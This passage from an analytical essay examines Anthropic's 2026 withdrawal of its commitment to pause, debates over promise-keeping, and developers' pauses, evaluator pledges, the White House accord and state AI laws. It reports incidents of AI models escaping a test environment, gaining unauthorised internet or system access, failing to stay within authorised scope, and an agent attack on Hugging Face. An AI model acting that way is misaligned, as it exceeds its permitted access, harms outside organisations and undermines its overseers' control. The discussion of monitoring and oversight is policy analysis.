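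Karnofsky also thinks people work harder towards goals they can reach. The old policy helped Anthropic resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. This required many busy departments to cooperate, and they did so because the policy made it a company goal. Protection against state-backed hackers was too distant a goal to motivate staff in the same way, and they were left choosing between long shots and ordinary improvements. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

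Version 3.0 therefore introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. If Anthropic misses one, its leaders will be annoyed and embarrassed, but it won't have to stop training models. Some people at the company doubted that the roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments, and Karnofsky calls whether it will be an open question.

Critics asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the old policy until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky conceded that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. But staff would have had two incompatible plans until then, and he doubted that using the clause would have alarmed anyone. He thought other companies would learn from a last-minute change that such commitments last only until they become inconvenient. He rejected adding the Roadmap and new risk reports to the old policy for similar reasons, since the people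 writing the reports would still have been under pressure to reach convenient conclusions.

He answered several other questions with notable frankness:

- **What will regulators conclude?** They may decide that companies' talk about safety is cheap, or that companies can't keep risks low without regulation. Karnofsky thinks that both are mostly true.
- **Could a unilateral pause ever be right?** Yes, and he has a private document describing when. He isn't confident enough of those conditions to turn them into a commitment.
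- **What stops other companies from copying the new format and publishing empty reports?** Nothing in the text does. He hopes that outsiders will compare the reports themselves, and says that such policies depend on having employees who take them seriously.
- **Why require external review only for extremely capable models?** Suitable reviewers are scarce. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations, and might become major donors to them.
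- **What is the point of a commitment that Anthropic can revise at any time?** Revising this one was hard. He started pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year.

The argument about distorted assessments seems to me the strongest of these, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the pause. Anthropic could have let someone else decide whether a model had reached a threshold, much as an independent reviewer could catch a promisor's false alarms. The shortage of impartial reviewers is a real obstacle, though a company with Anthropic's resources could have done a lot in two years to help create some.

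### Three options, or more

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused when its safeguards fell short, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and offered something in return. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company won't keep. Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative. They were less worried than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out.

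Anthropic had other options. It could have promised a pause of limited length, say three months, during which it would publish its evidence and try to persuade governments and rivals to act. That would have limited what the company gave up while still showing that it took the danger seriously. It could also have kept the commitment to pause for safeguards it knew how to build and dropped it only for the rest. Williams and Freund suggest further promises that depend on nobody else, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, or the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. They add that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

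### What Anthropic's staff had told people

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, is the source of the claim that Anthropic employees repeatedly described the policy as tying the company to the mast. He had been asking them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic wouldn't advance AI capabilities. Many denied that Anthropic had ever promised this and contrasted it with the scaling policy, which they said was an explicit commitment. Some told him the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. None told him the commitment depended on other companies adopting similar policies. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments to him had been consistent.

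Someone complained online that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence containing the commitment, and called the complaint lazy. After the 2026 change, Hubinger said critics were misusing this exchange, because he had been answering a claim that the policy was unclear and hadn't said that Anthropic would never revise it. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation. He now thought regulation extremely unlikely, and said people should have less faith in that approach.

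Hubinger is right about the literal meaning of what he wrote. But the person he was answering wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop, and as Habryka replied, that turned out to depend on whether its leaders still thought stopping was a good idea. Someone who asks a neighbour when he will repay a loan, and hears "on Friday, it's written down here", will reasonably expect the money on Friday, and the neighbour can't later defend himself by saying he was only explaining what the paper said.

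### Whether it was a promise, and to whom

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. Its critics accept this but dispute how far the right extended. The LessWrong commenter aysja argued that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the commitment to pause, which many saw as the whole point of the policy. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, as other projects of his had.

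Ross tests for unspoken conditions by asking whether the promisee would have accepted them at the time. If an Anthropic employee had told Habryka, "We'll pause, unless governments still haven't acted and our competitors are close behind," he would hardly have been reassured, since those were the circumstances in which he wanted Anthropic to pause. So the right to revise the policy probably didn't include a right to drop the pause for that reason, at least for people to whom staff had given personal assurances. People who had only read the policy have a weaker complaint, because Anthropic stated in it that it might change. For them, the policy was closer to Grotius's imperfect obligation, which falls short of a promise.

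The public as a whole couldn't have released Anthropic from the commitment, and nobody asked it to. The clearest claims belong to particular people, such as employees who joined because of the policy and critics who softened their criticism. According to aysja, people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky guessed that this was partly true, but said he had seen surprisingly little detail about who had promised what and who had acted on it. That detail matters a great deal on Thomson's view, which makes a wrong depend on loss, whereas on Scanlon's view the assurance itself was enough to make breaking the commitment wrong.

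Hurd would also ask whether Anthropic enriched itself at these people's expense. Habryka thinks it did, because the policy made working there socially acceptable and shielded the company from criticism. Amodei (2026) offers some support for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't specifically mention the commitment to pause, but it was among the company's best-known practices for more than two years.

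The harshest critics don't think Anthropic should have kept its word. Habryka considers the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says the company should never have published it. He wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but thinks stopping because of the policy would just look like self-sabotage. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting early that Anthropic wouldn't keep the promise was better than quietly breaking it just before a release, but he still thinks people should hold the company to account. Both treat the duty to keep the promise as one that still exists but was overridden, in Ross's sense.

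### Which reason Anthropic had

Anthropic's stated reason is a version of (c), that others are not keeping comparable commitments, though by its own account this was a forecast. The reason also does badly on Hobbes's test, under which a fear excuses breaking a promise only if it arises after the promise was made. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and METR's proposal that year discussed the possibility that careless developers would overtake careful ones. Eleven companies had since published frameworks of their own, so on paper rivals' commitments had become more comparable, though neither those rivals nor Anthropic had made a long, costly pause.

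Some of its staff gave reason (b), facts that nobody foresaw. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said that the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be. Karnofsky's account differs slightly, in that he says the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news and that he was mainly correcting flaws in the policy's design. This doesn't rule out (b), because the poor prospects could have been familiar by 2026 and still have been unforeseen in 2023. But if they were already familiar, it is harder to explain why Anthropic hadn't told people sooner that it no longer expected to carry out the pause.

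The grey zone is a better example of (b). Karnofsky says he overestimated how much tests of a model's capabilities would reveal about its risks, and few people in 2023 could have known how hard the tests would be to interpret. The security problem is a much weaker example. He admits that even then he thought it impossible to protect models from state-backed hackers if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported setting the goal anyway, partly because he expected companies to object to anything they couldn't achieve. Liberman would say this promise failed her test of realism from the start, in which case the main mistake was making it.

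The case also involves a good deal of (a), the temptation the commitment was meant to resist. A promise to pause is unnecessary while a company has no competitors and isn't about to build anything dangerous. Anthropic's commitment mattered only for a time when pausing would be expensive, and the company removed it when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Its staff may sincerely believe that pausing alone would make the world less safe, but they also have a lot of money at stake. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company's stock market debut in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion.

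### Whether rivals would have paused too

Karnofsky strongly denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But any player in a prisoner's dilemma would also see it as an opportunity. To support his denial, Karnofsky needs to show that some companies would prefer a race to a pause that everyone joined. They might think the danger is small, or fear that a general pause would leave them permanently behind.

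In the shared well example, if the tomato grower got only 0.5 from joint restraint and 1 when both water, Marta couldn't deter him by threatening to end the agreement, because he would be better off without it. If even one important AI company has preferences like these, a voluntary agreement won't restrain it, and only governments or other outside pressure could. Karnofsky doesn't name any such company, and he allows that the situation could change.

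A pause by Anthropic alone might still do some good, because it would prevent the company from losing control of a dangerous model of its own. Drake Thomas, another participant in the debate, makes the related moral argument that a virtuous agent doesn't impose a serious risk of extinction on the planet. Mowshowitz finds this argument reasonably strong. Williams made a similar point with his example of George and the weapons job.

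Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency in return. Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory gives this worry some support. He believes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy it. If that is right, rivals should feel less pressure to keep a practice once Anthropic has dropped it.

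Google DeepMind and Meta both published new frameworks in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's change, and outside reviewers thought both had weakened their pause commitments. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having influenced them but doesn't show that it did, since all three companies faced the same competition and lack of regulation. The history of one policy also can't show whether Anthropic would have paused if it had kept the commitment. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, and by April the estimated chance was close to zero. This indicates how little bettors trusted the commitment, but it is weaker evidence than seeing what a company does when it reaches the threshold with the commitment still in force.

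### Whether notice and new reports made up for it

Anthropic announced the change openly, months before it said it had reached the most important threshold, which gave people time to respond. But announcing that a commitment will be broken doesn't mean that the people it was made to have agreed to give it up. Marta may be right to warn her neighbours in July that she'll water in August, and the warning may help the tomato grower save some of his plants, but he hasn't agreed to let her water.

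In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and the most dangerous of those it uses internally. In each report, it has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for continuing depends heavily on how dangerous its rivals' models are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Williams and Freund think this is valuable and say no other leading developer explains its decisions in such a structured way. But they doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would attract as much attention as breaking a promise to pause. The reports also give people who relied on the pause an explanation of why Anthropic continued, rather than the restraint they expected.

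The early results are mixed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of its goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. This is some evidence that achievable goals motivate people, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

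METR has also examined how fast Anthropic is developing its models, using internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, but accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This may well be true, but much of the new transparency still depends on Anthropic's judgement.

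A filing of 10 November partly tested Karnofsky's claim that severe penalties discourage honest assessments. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under version 3.4, this can mean that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

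Karnofsky had said that the old policy would require a pause or slowdown once Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the comparable threshold. Nine months after removing that penalty, the company announced that it had met the new threshold, as he would have predicted. But Anthropic had other reasons to announce it, since companies selling shares have to disclose important risks, and investors might welcome news that AI is speeding up a company's research. It is also unclear whether the old policy would have required a pause yet, because the decision was about future models and the definition of the threshold had changed.

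Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin was still citing the abandoned commitments as evidence against the company. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But they don't answer Calvin's complaint, because making them doesn't bind the company to make similar choices in the future.

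Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", even as he delayed training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. He added that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least compare Anthropic's published test results and safeguards with the conditions for a pause, but they have no comparable way to check what its leaders believe.

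## Pauses, joint pledges and legal duties among AI developers in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or releases at least five times while competing hard with each other for customers. These decisions are some of the best evidence so far on whether AI developers will accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety. Their motives are harder to determine, because a company may pause to keep a commitment, deal with a problem, or reassure observers.

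### What the two companies paused

OpenAI's two-week training pause in August is the strongest candidate for a kept commitment, since the company's framework called for a pause if a model such as Astra reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. However, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI might well have paused after such an incident even if it had no framework. If the incident had not happened, the company might have interpreted the framework in a way that let it continue, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

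In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in response to another incident, in which a research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. By then it had tested its defences, fixed the weaknesses it found and restricted internet access. The framework arguably also supported a pause, since a company can hardly rely on safeguards that have just failed, but OpenAI's stated reason was the incident.

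OpenAI also decided for itself when the September pause could end. It announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

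In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company loses sales when it shelves a nearly finished model, whereas a short training pause mostly delays its work. Under if-then commitments, developers are supposed to act on worrying test results before release, as OpenAI reportedly did, whether or not its framework strictly required it in this case.

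Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four such cases that the company had reported by the end of September. Anthropic's policy contains three promises to delay or to match a rival's safeguards, but none covers this situation, so the incidents are more likely than the policy to have led to the pauses.

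Anthropic's last delay is harder to attribute to an incident or a commitment. In November it put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, until January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the delay could last longer than the planned six weeks and that Amodei denied any incident had prompted it. He presented the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. These steps also included moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

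### How much the delays cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a commentary site. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and did not slow down to match.

Anthropic continued to sell its existing models despite the delay. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says that Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they meant to moderate the pace of development, not stop it. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which would be a more direct sacrifice if it lasts.

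Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One day's share price is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to other news or expecting worse. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any voluntary delay would ruin a company's business.

These cases partly contradict Karnofsky's warning that a company which pauses alone will look deluded and lose its lead. A leading company slowed down while a rival carried on, and nothing dramatic followed within days. But Karnofsky was worried about a halt lasting perhaps years, and a six-week delay can't show what would happen during one that long.

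The cases also do not show that companies will pause anyway, making commitments unnecessary. Nobody could have relied on Anthropic's November delay before the company announced it, and if Anthropic starts training in January with its security work half finished, it will not break any promise to delay longer. Only OpenAI's August pause clearly matched something a company had promised beforehand, and even then an incident prompted it.

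### A letter, an essay and a pledge

During these unilateral pauses, people in the industry were trying to arrange a slowdown that everyone would join. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes its request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the number of signatories soon rose to 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

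The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the tools in place in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not promise to slow down themselves, even if others also slowed down. The letter is therefore evidence of what they wanted, and Grotius would have classed it as a statement of their present thinking.

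In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He argued that AI systems were speeding up the development of their own successors, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
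2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. The second requires an agreement between competitors, and Amodei warned that some forms of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, even if their motive is safety.

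The first step makes the second more feasible, because companies that agree to slow down need a way to detect cheating. A rival can't see whether Anthropic has secretly started a large training run, but an evaluator working inside the company might notice. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said his company would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a much smaller change than Amodei wanted, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

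### Whether the evaluator pledge has been kept

Anthropic acted on its pledge within about five weeks, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors use. CNA also reports that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model design.

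According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR may also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This helps guard against redactions made to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic has created three levels of access, and METR was the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

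OpenAI followed in November with its own arrangements for METR and three other organisations. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for making the commitment but thinks neither gives evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect and find the arrangement expensive and annoying.

His criticism seems fair, but it partly depends on what "employee-like" meant, since many employees can't see everything either. Ross's test is which unspoken conditions people who heard the pledge in September would have accepted. They would probably have accepted that evaluators can't publish customers' data. They would have been less happy about restrictions that stop evaluators from seeing how a model was trained, since Amodei had specifically included training in the evaluators' work.

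The pledge was also much less of a burden than a pause. It meant an evaluator's salary and a few awkward meetings, which are minor for a large AI company, and it may attract candidates who care about safety. It is therefore unsurprising that both companies have largely kept it. A harder test will come if METR reports that a company is breaking its own rules just before an important release.

### The White House accord

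On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a two-page document known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its substance. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems;
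2. an internal team with the authority to check that those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but that they were committed to them whether or not anyone required it. Although they signed together, each company's commitment is therefore unilateral in form, and Google would still have to appoint an auditor if xAI never did.

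None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, or requires it to stop if an auditor finds something alarming. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which required companies to stop at their own risk thresholds. It is stronger on verification, because a company that promises an outside audit can't rely on assessing itself. But the accord sets no standard for the auditor's access, so a company could comply while giving its auditor much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

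Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and he may be right, since most of the theories discussed earlier hold that a promise can bind people without a court to enforce it. But the people the accord is meant to protect can't find out about a breach unless an auditor or employee tells them. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. An internal team with authority on paper won't help much if executives can ignore its warnings too.

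### Those who reject a slowdown

Trump signed the accord but refused to support slower development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This applies reason (c), that others are not keeping comparable commitments, to countries. If China doesn't slow down, American restraint might only change who builds the most powerful systems.

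This objection is stronger the longer a slowdown lasts. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than about six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. But in his September essay, he hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. On those figures, American companies couldn't slow down that long on their own and stay ahead. The plan would need either Chinese cooperation or restrictions on China that widened the lead, and Amodei proposed pursuing both.

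These two aims may conflict. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's support for denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect American dominance. Chinese leaders have an interest in saying so, but they could reasonably wonder why they should help slow a race while their opponent uses the time to get further ahead.

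Other critics distrusted whoever would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that rules written with the largest companies' help would keep smaller ones out. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, instead distrusted the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that an unrestrained race was dangerous but asked why the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of a company that was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public.

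Both critics have noticed a real conflict of interest. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that freezes everyone's position, just as it can gain from racing when it expects to win. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea. Some people think Amodei's proposals are too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

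### What the law adds

A law can let a government enforce a safety framework that was previously only a company's statement about itself. It matters a great deal whether the law also limits what the company may write in it.

| | Main duty | Can a company weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker text? |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Publish a framework and follow it | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons |
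| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Similar, with faster reporting of incidents | Yes |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Outside audits | An audit against the company's own text wouldn't prevent it |
| **The EU's AI Act** | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Not by that alone, because the duty exists apart from the framework |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This addresses one of Stelling and colleagues' complaints, that companies weakened their commitments without explaining why. The rule doesn't prevent a company from weakening its commitments for a bad reason if it publishes that reason.

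The law could even encourage vagueness. A company that promises to stop 99% of misuse attempts can now be penalized if it stops 95%, while a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards runs little risk of a penalty. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that the company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. There may be innocent reasons for having two, such as the law's list of required topics. But readers of the better-known policy can't assume that California will enforce it.

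The penalties are also small. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Lawfare gives the revenue threshold for both SB 53 and the RAISE Act as $500 million a year, so California's maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002%, which is unlikely to change a decision about an important model. The embarrassment of breaking a safety law might change that decision, particularly at a company with public shareholders.

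New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No company could have escaped that standard by editing its own policy. The final RAISE Act mostly follows California's approach instead. Audits of the kind in SB 315 would make it harder for developers to quietly ignore their frameworks. The Decoder lists SB 315 with the other two among the transparency bills Anthropic backed.

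The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce the model's risks and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. A company may still rewrite its framework, but it must then persuade European officials that the new version controls the risks well enough. This takes the final judgement away from the company that made the promise, and none of the American laws does so to the same extent.

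Two disputes show what litigation over these duties might involve. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken both SB 53 and the company's own framework. OpenAI denied this, relying on its narrower reading of the framework. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a California law on unauthorised computer access. They cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. Their claim concerns harm to others, so OpenAI couldn't defeat it just by showing it had followed its own framework.

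Amodei's November proposals would bring American law closer to the European model. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model, and a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds at which companies must show better safety. Amodei no longer thinks voluntary action is sufficient, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord, and Duball described Congress as at an impasse.

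Amodei wants a law that bars developers from using a much more capable new model to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has already adopted its own waiting period of 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what a company will do alone.
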